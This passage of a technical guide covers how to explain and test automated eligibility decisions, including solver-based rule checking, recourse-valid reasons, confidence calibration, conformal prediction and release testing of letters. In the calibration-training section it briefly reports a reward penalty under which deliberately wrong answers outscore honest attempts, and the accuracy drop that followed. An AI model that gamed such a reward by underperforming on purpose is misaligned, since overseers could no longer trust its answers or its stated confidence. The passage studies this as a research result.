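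On the 552 pairs, VERDICT scored 0.900 with GPT-4.1, against 0.884 for its best competitor. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 0.754 and 0.691. On the 363 pairs, VERDICT scored 0.828 with GPT-5-mini, against 0.776 for the best competitor. The solver therefore did not reduce accuracy, and it seems to have helped weaker models more.

A stronger argument for the solver is that it applies the stated defaults for missing information the same way every time. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini received verified facts, with each gap filled according to those defaults, but their decisions matched what the defaults required in only 71% to 81% of cases.

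The pivotal flip rate measures whether the conditions a system calls pivotal really are:

pivotal flip rate = cases in which the decision changed ÷ cases tested

When a system rejected a patient, a language model edited the patient's record so that the stated obstacles no longer applied. A second model checked the edit, and the system then decided again. A clinician later reviewed a sample of the edited records, and the researchers used her judgments to correct the rates.

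| System | Flip rate | Corrected rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 84.3% | 80.9% (56.0% to 95.0%) |
| GPT-4.1, checking each criterion before deciding | 65.0% | 72.7% (65.0% to 82.3%) |
| GPT-4.1, single optimised prompt | 48.9% | 51.4% (39.8% to 67.9%) |
| GPT-4.1, the same system asked to list the necessary changes | 57.7% | 55.8% (44.1% to 66.9%) |
| GPT-4.1, an earlier published matching method | 26.6% | 24.1% (17.4% to 29.7%) |

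VERDICT's lead is less certain than the uncorrected rates suggest. The clinician accepted only 7 of the 15 edited VERDICT records she reviewed, so its interval is wide and overlaps the best language model's. The test also covered only rejections, although an approved patient may need to know what would make them ineligible.

### What the solver's guarantee covers

Within VERDICT's formal version of a case, the pivotal flip rate is 100%. The solver has already found values that make the formula true, so rerunning it with those values must reverse the decision. The 84.3% figure is lower because the system had to reread the text after it was edited, and either the edit or the reading could be wrong.

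The guarantee does not cover the translation from text to logic. A separate language model audited the translation of 348 criteria from 40 trials. It judged 99.6% of the individual conditions correct, but only 94.3% of the complete criteria, mainly because of errors in negation and in how conditions combined. In at least four trials, the translation also left out part of a numerical range, for example by turning "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18". A 70-year-old would pass that test, and the trace would correctly show that she met the coded condition.

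Translation errors changed 10 of the 363 decisions. They were a smaller problem than missing information, which accounted for 31 of the 59 cases in which VERDICT disagreed with the official judgments. But translation errors are hard to notice, and the researchers warn that a formal trace may lead reviewers to check the extracted evidence less carefully than they would ordinary prose.

*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) shows both the benefit and the weakness of this design. On airline baggage fees, four open models calculated the right total at most 38% of the time when they read the policy themselves. With a solver, the three larger models were right 94% to 100% of the time. On income tax, however, all four scored 31% with the solver. The models extracted the facts separately but shared one translation of the tax rules, so that translation was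 probably at fault.

An agency can check its translation of a policy into formal rules before using it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) splits the policy into numbered requirements and checks whether every requirement has a formal rule and every formal rule has a basis in the text. A language model then describes each formal rule in plain English without seeing the original, and software compares that description with the original. This would probably catch the missing upper age limit. The method's final check is weaker because the same underlying model both translates the policy and judges the resulting decisions, so it could misread a clause the same way twice.

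Reviewers need to check separately how the system interprets each case. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a language model answers true-or-false questions about a document and gives evidence for each answer. A separate program then applies the rule to those answers. A reviewer can compare each answer with the passage that supports it without having to read the rule's logic.

### When several rules bar a request

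Even a correct citation can mislead. In the housing case, a letter that cited only the asset rule would mislead the family. An explanation passes Arunkumar V's test of recourse validity if changing the facts it cites, but not the request, could reverse the decision. The request must stay the same because telling a student who applied for one kind of grant only to apply for another doesn't give them recourse.

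A reason, in this analysis, is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the denial whatever the other facts are. The family has two:

R₁ = {net assets}

R₂ = {ownership, suitability, sale status}

Let Δ be the set of facts that the explanation cites, leaving out any that define the request. The explanation is recourse-valid if and only if

Δ ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every reason R

The cited facts must include at least one from every reason, which makes them a hitting set. If the explanation misses a reason entirely, changing the cited facts leaves that reason intact, and it is enough for another denial. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts would help, the remaining facts guarantee the denial by themselves, so they must contain a complete reason that the explanation missed.

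A letter that cites only the assets has Δ = {net assets}, which contains no fact from R₂. Adding any one of the three property facts would make the letter recourse-valid. Citing one reason is enough only if that reason shares a fact with every other reason.

An agency can therefore work out from its rules alone, before running a language model, how often giving a single reason will mislead people. Arunkumar V examined seven rule systems: two for access to documents and code, two for software containers, and three for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of them, at least 95% of the denials with several reasons could not be reversed by addressing just one. In the seventh, an example policy for code repositories, the reasons all involved the user's role, so addressing any one of them was enough to reverse the denial.

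### How often models' explanations gave recourse

Arunkumar V then scored 141,750 explanations from the 20 language models. A model extracted the facts each explanation cited, and a program computed whether changing them could reverse the denial. Arunkumar V also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and the automatic verdicts matched 95% of those labels.

When a denial had several reasons, checking whether the cited reasons were true did not reveal which explanations gave recourse. The study measured this with AUROC, the chance that a check scores a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse above one that does not, so guessing gives 0.5. The check scored 0.49 on these denials across all 20 models, compared with 0.93 for the small open models on denials with only one reason. Even among explanations that gave one reason in full, 37% would have left the person denied.

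Three language models acting as judges did little better when asked whether the reasons were correct. They rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.62, which fits the near-chance results for judges on RGDT-Bench. But when asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. An organisation should therefore check a judge against exact results from its own rules before relying on it.

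Explanations from every group of models, including the commercial ones, were recourse-valid less often as the number of reasons grew. The table shows the average share that were recourse-valid.

| Separate reasons | 11 small open models | The same models, asked for every rule | Five commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| Three | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| Four or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

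Asking for every rule helped the commercial models much less than the open ones, adding at most five percentage points. It also made explanations less precise. The small models cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and for 10 of the 11, a larger share of the cited facts was irrelevant to the denial. Letting models reason first also helped. Four open models that had given recourse in 40% to 77% of cases then did so in 89% to 99%.

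These results suggest a problem for US lenders, because the official commentary on Regulation B states that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. If an applicant failed five rules, each sufficient to reject her, a lender could follow that advice and give her four true reasons, and she would still be rejected after fixing all four. A lender with strict cutoffs should at least tell her that there are other reasons.

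A recourse-valid explanation can still contain bad advice, since it only has to cite the right facts. A letter could name both the family's assets and its home, then advise the family to reduce its savings to $105,000, which is still over the limit. When three small models had to specify the exact change needed, following their advice would have reversed the denial only 17% to 21% of the time. An agency that owns the rules can avoid sending such advice by first running each proposed change through the engine.

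The models also depended on having access to the policy. Gemma-4-31B gave recourse in every multi-reason housing denial when it had the rules, but in only 15% without them. An organisation should therefore not ask a language model to explain a system's decision without giving the model that system's rules.

### Rules that are vague, conflict or leave discretion

Some policies do not settle a case even when everyone agrees on the facts. Nair, Lipka and Daly included a workplace policy with rules such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs or alcohol. The solver gave no consistent advantage on this policy, as models classified 93% to 97% of situations correctly with the solver and 95% to 96% without it.

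The rules were simple, but judging whether a situation fell under them was difficult. The language model made that judgment when it extracted the facts. If it records "harassment: yes", the solver only has to conclude that the person broke the rule against harassment. The trace would cite the right clause but omit the reasoning behind the "yes". An explanation of such a decision should quote the conduct, state why it counts as harassment and identify who or what made that judgment.

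Rules can also allow more than one answer. The airline's policy did not specify which of a passenger's bags travelled free, and the choice could change the fee. For 94 of 300 queries, the solver found two or three valid answers. The researchers had it choose the cheapest, which is sensible but not required by the policy. If a system breaks ties less generously, its explanation should tell the passenger that the policy permitted a lower fee.

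When one rule permits a request and another forbids it, the system can resolve the conflict with a convention such as deny-overrides, which is itself a policy choice. The explanation should cite both rules and state which takes priority and why. Otherwise the person may find the permission in the published policy and reasonably conclude that the system made a mistake.

Experts also disagree about how to treat information missing from a record. In the VERDICT study, a clinician initially disagreed with the reference labels on 15 of 32 patient-trial pairs. After seeing the arguments, she called ten of the 15 ambiguous. In those cases, a strict reader could reject a patient whose record did not mention a requirement, while a screening clinic could check it at the first visit. An explanation that only called such a patient ineligible would not show that another reading was also defensible.

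The housing regulation leaves a similar gap. It lets a family show that its home is too small, but does not fix a number of rooms. Suppose the family has five members and the home has two bedrooms. The agency could write:

> We treated your two-bedroom home as large enough for five people because our occupancy guide allows up to three people per bedroom. The guide is our own, and the regulation does not say how many bedrooms a family needs, so you can ask the hearing officer to take a different view. If the officer agrees with you, the home will no longer be a ground for denial, but your savings will still be over the limit.

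To write the last sentence, the agency has to run its rules under each reasonable interpretation. If the results are all the same, the agency can say so in the letter. If they differ, a person should choose an interpretation before the agency issues the decision, and should record the choice, the reasons for it and the rejected alternative. Asking a language model to choose and write a confident justification would only hide the fact that the decision involved discretion.

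A person may also accept that the agency applied a rule correctly but object to the rule itself. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that even when a rule is enforced exactly, someone is still responsible for choosing it, judging whether it is adequate and revising it. The explanation should therefore name the body that adopted each rule. The family can ask the agency to change its occupancy guide, but would have to raise any objection to the asset limit with the federal government.

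## Stating how confident the system is

A notice can cite the right rules and still depend on a document that the system could barely read. A confidence figure can warn a reviewer about this, but only if the reviewer knows what it refers to. "95% confident" in a decision record could mean any of the following:

- The system read an input correctly, such as the balance on the bank statement.
- A rule applies, for example because the family's home counts as suitable.
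- The decision is right.
- The explanation is faithful.

### Four figures for one family

Suppose the family's documents are poor scans, and the system has a 0.95 probability of having read the assets correctly and a 0.80 probability of having read the ownership of the home correctly. We assume that the two readings are independent and that, if the system misread a fact, the true fact would not bar the family. Either fact is enough for a denial, so the denial is wrong only if the system misread both. The probability of that is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, so the denial is right with a probability of 0.99. But the letter gives both reasons, and the probability that both are true is only 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. If the agency considered only the 99%, about one such family in four would get a letter with at least one false reason.

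The readings might not be independent, since one faulty scanner could blur both pages. In the worst case, the system misreads the deed whenever it misreads the statement, and the probability that the decision is right is only 0.95.

Uncertainty about the rule lowers the figures further. If the probability that the home counts as suitable is 0.90, the probability that the property bar applies is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. The probability that both reasons are true is then 0.68, although the probability that the decision is right is still almost 0.99.

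An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. For example, a letter can faithfully cite the home as a reason for the decision even if the system misread the deed. The methods below estimate only whether an answer is correct, so a figure for faithfulness has to come from tests on similar cases.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A system is calibrated if, among the decisions it makes with confidence p, a fraction p are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that calibration is a property of a whole set of predictions. A model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which answers are wrong.

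The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An engineer sorts past decisions into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of decisions in group b and N is the total. The table shows a worked example for an invented set of 500 decisions.

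| Stated confidence | Decisions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of all decisions × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 279 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 0.80 | 120 | 84 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.024 |
| 0.60 | 80 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| Total | 500 | 403 | 0.806 | | 0.052 |

The error of 0.052 means that stated confidence differs from actual accuracy by about five percentage points on average. This figure depends on how the engineer groups the decisions, and small groups give unreliable estimates. If the system's true accuracy in the last group were 60%, it would still get 40 or fewer of the 80 decisions right about one time in 20.

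Confidence figures can have a low calibration error without being useful. If the system had given all 500 decisions a confidence of 0.806, its calibration error would be zero, but the figures would not help a reviewer choose which decisions to check. The Brier score and AUROC both reveal this problem. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. It is 0.134 for the figures in the table and 0.156 for the constant figure. AUROC, used earlier to score checks on explanations, here measures how often a correct decision has a higher confidence than a wrong one. It is 0.76 for the table and 0.5 for the constant figure. An organisation should report AUROC or the Brier score alongside the calibration error.

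### Ways to obtain a figure

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. These probabilities can work well as a measure of confidence in a narrow task. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts digital records from handwritten registers for the government of Bangladesh. The system's confidence in a field, such as a plot number, is the lowest probability of any token in that field. This measure separated correct from wrong fields with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97. The probability of the first token alone was close to useless on the registers' index pages, because a misread digit is often not the first digit.

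That model had trained on about 130,000 pages of the same kind. Models without such training give weaker signals. According to *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), one reason is that a model can copy noise from a bad scan with high probability, because the probabilities concern the text it generates, not the quality of the page. The paper therefore combines the probabilities with other evidence, such as image quality and whether two separate extractions agree.

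An organisation can also ask the model how confident it is, but the answers tend to cluster on a few round numbers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence figures across a set of film reviews, and more than half of its answers were 95%. This leaves few thresholds to choose from. One threshold set aside 23.6% of the reviews and gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98% required the next threshold, which set aside 39.7%.

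One remedy adjusts the stated confidence using the probabilities the model gave to the digits. If the model writes "95%" but gave the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, that digit contributes 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87, and adding the 5 gives 92%. With this method, reaching 98% accuracy required setting aside only 28.1% of the reviews.

A third option is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This takes more compute and misses systematic errors. If a model reads a smudged 3 as an 8 every time, all five samples will agree. The table compares these methods on Qwen3-32B, with results averaged over four classification tasks. Cost is relative to producing the answer alone.

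| Method | AUROC | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's token | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0× |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7× |
| Stated confidence, weighted by digit probabilities | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7× |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0× |
| Average stated confidence over four samples | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8× |

Calibration errors above 0.2 are too large for any of these figures to be taken literally.

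A separately trained estimator can do much better. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, built one at the Singaporean bank OCBC for fields that language models had extracted from invoices and order forms. It checks whether the print is legible, whether the value is where that field normally appears on similar documents, and whether the value passes tests such as net plus tax equalling the total. It can also check whether a second model extracts the same value. Its AUROC was 0.91 or higher on all three sets of documents, compared with 0.54 to 0.74 for stated confidence and agreement among samples. The estimator needs past documents with verified values, which a bank or a benefits agency usually has.

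If a system's confidence figures rank cases well but are too high, engineers can correct them afterwards. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several methods, including histogram binning, which replaces each figure with the accuracy observed at that level. In the example of 500 decisions, 0.95 would become 0.93, 0.80 would become 0.70 and 0.60 would become 0.50. The correction works only while new cases resemble those used to measure the accuracy.

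### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s, gives a set of possible answers instead of a single figure. The set contains the right answer with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. The method works with any model, though a poor model often produces sets too large to be useful.

Suppose a language model assigns probabilities to "approve" and "deny". The agency takes 99 past applications with known correct outcomes and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct outcome. It uses the 90th smallest score as its threshold. If the threshold is 0.70, the set of possible outcomes for a new application includes every outcome with a probability of at least 0.30. An application with 0.90 for "deny" gets a set containing only "deny". One with 0.65 for "deny" and 0.35 for "approve" gets a set containing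 both, so a person should decide it.

The guarantee requires the new case and the past cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new kind of applicant, a redesigned form or a change in how the organisation runs the model can break this assumption. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small language models on a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, aiming for sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time. With identical settings for calibration and use, the average was 90.2%. When the same models were calibrated on the same questions under other settings for numerical precision and randomness, the average fell to 63.9%, and to 50.8% for the worst combination. The loss was sometimes mild on other benchmarks, so an organisation cannot predict it and should recalibrate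 after any change of settings.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) illustrates this with a skin clinic whose patients are 95% white and 5% Black. The sets could contain the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients and only 62% of Black patients, and the overall rate would still be above 90%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) reports that some applied papers nevertheless describe the guarantee as a personalised measure of uncertainty. A guarantee for every individual is impossible without further assumptions, but an agency can calibrate separately for groups it can identify.

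The 90% also does not apply to the cases an agency would automate, which are those with a single outcome. Suppose 40 of 100 applications get both outcomes and 60 get only one, which is wrong in 10 cases. The sets contain the right outcome 90% of the time, but one in six of the single outcomes is wrong. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem with a related procedure that limits the error rate among the accepted fields.

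### How well current models are calibrated

Language models tend to be overconfident, especially on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. On some easy sets they were underconfident. For guesses of a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. An agency that measures calibration mainly on routine applications could therefore badly overestimate how well calibrated the system is on difficult ones.

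Some newer models do better. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores on 200 multiple-choice questions, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, had the worst score, 0.367, so a recent release date does not guarantee good calibration.

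A much harder test shows that poorly calibrated figures can still be useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open geometry problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average stated chance was 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3%. Including only problems the model rated highly probably made the gap larger. But it solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and only 5 of the other 70.

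Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked developers' reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. An organisation buying a model therefore has to measure calibration on its own cases.

### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers and gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a penalty for miscalibration:

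reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%. On questions like those in training, the calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and accuracy was almost the same. On six other sets of questions, the error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. An error of 0.21 is still large, so a supplier's result on its own test may not carry over to benefit applications.

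Too large a penalty can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a doubled penalty in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Under that penalty, a model with a 40% chance of answering a question correctly earns −0.08 on average if it tries and honestly states 40%, but zero if it deliberately answers wrongly and states 0%. A small Qwen model's accuracy on the hardest questions in one dataset was 9.6% with the doubled penalty, 20.3% with the original penalty and 21.0% when the reward was for correctness alone.

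Training can also lower the calibration error without making wrong answers easier to identify. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained another Qwen model with Damani and colleagues' reward. The calibration error fell, but AUROC did not improve, because the model kept giving one of a few high confidence figures. AUROC had risen in Damani and colleagues' test, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the data. Wang and colleagues got better results by first training the model on examples with confidence levels spread evenly from low to high.

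### Thresholds for automation and review

The main use of a confidence figure is to decide what happens to a case next. A higher threshold means fewer errors among automated decisions but more work for reviewers. For the 500 decisions in the earlier example, the agency has these options:

| Automate decisions with stated confidence of | Share automated | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 7.0% |
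| 0.80 or more | 84% | 13.6% |
| 0.60 or more | 100% | 19.4% |

The right threshold depends on what errors cost. If reviewers always decide correctly, automation is worthwhile when the probability of a correct decision is above

1 − cost of a review / cost of a wrong decision

If a review costs $60 and a wrongful refusal costs $2,000, the threshold is 0.97. The agency should then automate none of the 500 decisions, because even the group with a stated confidence of 0.95 is right only 93% of the time. A wrongful approval may cost a different amount, so refusals and approvals may need different thresholds.

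Jin and colleagues measured this trade-off on real and synthetic documents. The table gives the share of fields that their system could accept without review when it combined two language models.

| Documents | At most 5% errors | At most 10% errors | At most 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic invoices | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |
| Advertising order forms | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |

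If the system used only the models' stated confidence, it could accept at most 7% of fields while keeping errors within the 10% limit. Even a 10% error rate is far too high for a decision that depends on several fields.

In the Bangladeshi system, a person checks every page, but index pages get only a quick check if every field has a confidence of at least 0.99. Of the test pages, 52.8% met this threshold, and 99.3% of those were entirely correct. Results varied with the handwriting, and in 5 of the 15 test villages, fewer than 99% of these pages were entirely correct. Munim and colleagues therefore recommend starting each new village with a stricter threshold and auditing the pages that got a quick check.

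The right response to a low confidence figure depends on its cause. If the deed is illegible, a reviewer may not be able to read it either, so the agency should ask the family for a clearer copy. If the file is complete but the regulation doesn't settle whether the home is large enough, more documents won't help and a person has to use judgment.

An agency that owes people true reasons should apply a confidence threshold to each cited fact as well as to the decision as a whole. With the poor scans, the decision as a whole has a confidence of 0.99 and would pass a threshold of 0.97, even though the letter may well contain a false reason. If the agency also checked each fact, it would hold the letter back because the confidence for ownership is only 0.80.

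### When equally good models disagree

Two models can be equally accurate and perfectly calibrated and still give the same person very different probabilities. Suppose a lender has four equally large groups of applicants. Those with both a steady job and savings repay 90% of the time, those with only one of the two repay 50% of the time, and those with neither repay 10% of the time. One model uses only job status. It gives applicants with a steady job a 70% chance of repaying and everyone else 30%, which matches the actual repayment rates of those two groups. A second model uses only savings. It gives applicants with savings 70% and everyone else 30%, which also matches their actual rates. An applicant with a steady job and no savings gets 70% from the first model and 30% from the second. If the cutoff is 50%, she gets the loan only if the lender chose the first model.

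No calibration test on either model alone would reveal this. The lender can find it by training several models of similar accuracy and comparing their results for each applicant. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes several measures, including the prediction range, which is the difference between the highest and lowest probability that the models give one person. In the example, the range is 40 percentage points. The decision record could store the range beside the confidence figure, since the applicant may be able to use the range to contest the refusal.

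The problem is more serious in some settings than in others. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that many good models for predicting reoffending can exist and still mostly agree. It also points out that disagreement matters when the models' predictions fall on both sides of the cutoff. If the cutoff is 50%, a range from 75% to 95% changes nothing, but a range from 45% to 55% can reverse the decision. An institution could resolve such cases in the person's favour, as the paper suggests, or send them to a reviewer. Agreement does not prove accuracy, though, because models trained on the same flawed data can all be wrong in the same way.

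### A number, a word or nothing

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research showing that people tend to act on a wrong answer if it sounds confident and to double-check a right one if it sounds hesitant. This is a reason to express doubt when it exists and to leave out any confidence figure that nobody has tested. The research concerns how people react to a model's tone, so it doesn't show whether confidence is better stated as a number or in words.

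A number suits a reviewer with many findings to check, because she can start with the most doubtful. It should come with an explanation of what it measures, for example "the system read 97 of 100 similar balances correctly". Most applicants find words easier, but "likely" can mean 60% to one reader and 90% to another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention the argument that accurate numbers can mislead if the wording around them sounds unnatural, because people interpret a model's statements as they would a person's.

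A confidence figure can be useful even if the reader never sees it. In the Bangladeshi system, it is used to choose between a quick and a full check. Operators worked about three times faster with the system than by typing, with no loss of accuracy, though most of the gain came from having a draft to correct. Another reason not to show the overall figure to the person affected is that "We are 99% sure that this denial is right" could discourage the family from appealing, even though one of the two reasons for the denial has a one in five chance of being false.

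Microsoft's design guidelines say it is a common pitfall to explain a decision when the system's confidence is low, and recommend communicating the uncertainty in words or numbers instead. This is design advice, not an experimental result. A US lender could not follow it after refusing credit, because it must give the applicant reasons however unsure its model was, so it has to deal with the uncertainty before it decides.

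The housing agency can do the same. A number would not help the family with the illegible deed, but a specific request would:

> We could not clearly read the owner's name on the deed you sent us. Please send a clearer copy by March 16. We will not decide your application before then.

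## Testing and logging explanations

An organisation can test an explanation by comparing it with the decision record, or by changing the case and checking whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. The comparison takes little computation, so the organisation can run it on every letter before sending it. Changing cases requires extra runs of the system, so an organisation would normally do that on a sample before releasing a new version of the model, prompt, rules or letter template.

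### The release procedure

The order of the steps matters. If the balance in a letter isn't on the bank statement, there is no point in testing whether that balance caused the denial. In the housing case, the agency would do the following:

1. Check that every cited input exists and says what the letter claims. Software can confirm that $112,000 appears on page 2 of the statement. On a sample of letters, a person should also confirm that the figure is the closing balance and that the account is the family's.
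2. Check that every cited rule exists in the policy version the system used. A letter that gives the asset limit as $100,000 fails if the rules in force that day set it at $105,574.
3. Change the facts that the letter names as decisive and rerun the decision. Lowering the assets to $92,000 should leave the denial in place but remove the assets from the letter. Adding a sale listing as well should lead to approval. The pivotal flip rate and recourse validity are ways to score the results.
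4. Make an irrelevant change in the same document as a control, such as a different branch address on the bank statement. The decision and the reasons should stay the same.
5. Repeat the unchanged case several times and compare the reasons as well as the decisions.
6. Compare the reasons that different groups of applicants receive.

A rule system tested alone will pass the fourth and fifth steps, but the language model that reads documents for it may fail them, so the agency has to test the two together.

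arc42, a project that publishes templates for documenting software, offers sample criteria for a lending system. Every factor in an explanation must match data recorded at the time of the decision. In a monthly audit of at least 500 decisions, at least 98% of the explanations must be understandable and fully supported, and no critical reason for a refusal may lack support. These criteria cover roughly the first two steps. They would pass a notice that gave true reasons but omitted the main cause, such as the neighbourhood in the mortgage experiment. They also limit an explanation to three factors, which is too few for an applicant who failed four rules.

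Comparing groups needs its own sample, because each letter can pass its check even if the agency treats groups differently overall. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which every software agent passed its own check but the agents together disadvantaged one group. The agency can start by changing only details that suggest a group, such as a name, and comparing the decisions and reasons. It can then compare the letters of real applicants who failed the same rules. Suppose 96% of the letters in English name both grounds for denial, but only 85% of those in Spanish do. Even if every letter were true, Spanish-speaking families would more often fix one problem and then be refused for the other. Comparing all applicants without matching them would reveal less, since groups with different incomes would get different reasons even from a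 fair system.

### A test of models' reasons for rejecting a candidate

Rastogi's September 2026 study shows how to build the third and fourth steps, and how they can mislead. In the study, models generated descriptions of what was missing from the profile of a candidate answer they had rejected. One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its stated reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall* was that the film's profile did not mention the director's death.

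Rastogi then added one sentence to a profile and asked again. Each case had four versions:

| Added sentence | In the rejected candidate's profile | In the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| States the missing fact | Tests the stated reason | Tests whether the fact matters elsewhere |
| Irrelevant, of similar length | Control | Control |

A fifth, unedited version confirmed that the models repeated their original choices in all 1,264 cases. For *The Hole in the Wall*, only adding the missing date of death to its own profile changed the choice. The added date was false, but this didn't affect the test, which concerned only whether the profile lacked a date.

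In the first part of the study, three models answered about 380 questions with usable results. In 25 cases, a model switched to the rejected candidate when it received the missing fact but not when it received the irrelevant sentence. The opposite happened in 7 cases. The odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57, with a 95% interval from 1.54 to 8.26. Although this ratio is large, the difference of 18 cases is less than 5% of the total.

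Rastogi designed the study to detect a difference when the same fact was missing from the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. The counts there were 17 and 6, but Rastogi made 12 comparisons in all, and with that many, some are likely to look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the difference was not significant (p = 0.24, well above the usual limit of 0.05). The result with the odds ratio of 3.57 remained significant after the correction (p = 0.02), but it did not replicate in three other models. Its odds ratio also fell to 2.00 in the third of cases where the two added sentences were closest in fluency.

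The strongest result concerned where an irrelevant sentence was placed, not the missing fact. When models chose among six candidates, 36 switches occurred only when the sentence was in the rejected candidate's profile, and 9 only when the same sentence was in the other profile. A tester who compared each edited case only with the original would have counted some of those switches as evidence for the stated reason. The control therefore has to go in the same place as the real edit, which in the housing case means the same page of the same document.

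An error in the software that extracted choices from the models' answers nearly changed the conclusions. Models often wrote their choice and then named the candidate they had ruled out, and the software recorded the rejected candidate as the choice in 17.1% of the answers that Rastogi could check. Without the correction, six of the 12 comparisons would have appeared significant instead of four. An agency that uses software to extract "approved" or "denied" from a model's reply should have people read a sample of the replies before it trusts any test result.

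The first step of the release procedure would catch the false complaints mentioned earlier, the roughly 32% in which the "missing" fact was in the profile. That figure appears to come from a pilot with three models and 40 questions, so the rate in a benefits system could be quite different.

### Repeating the same case

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how the model decides.

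Comparing only the final decisions can hide large differences between runs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs of financial agents on invented cases. On a set of data problems, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but it used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, it quarantined a record with a negative trade price in all three runs, but called a tool to refer the case to a person in only one.

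Some of the agreement may have come from the software rather than the models. When the software could not find a decision in a model's reply, it filled in a default and logged it the same way as a real answer.

The number of repeats also affects the result. If a model gives one reason 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that all k runs agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. An agency comparing two systems should therefore run both the same number of times. It should compare the facts and clauses that the letters cite rather than their wording. If six letters cite the family's assets and four cite its home, the model may be leaving out one of two real grounds in each letter.

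### When a language model can judge explanations

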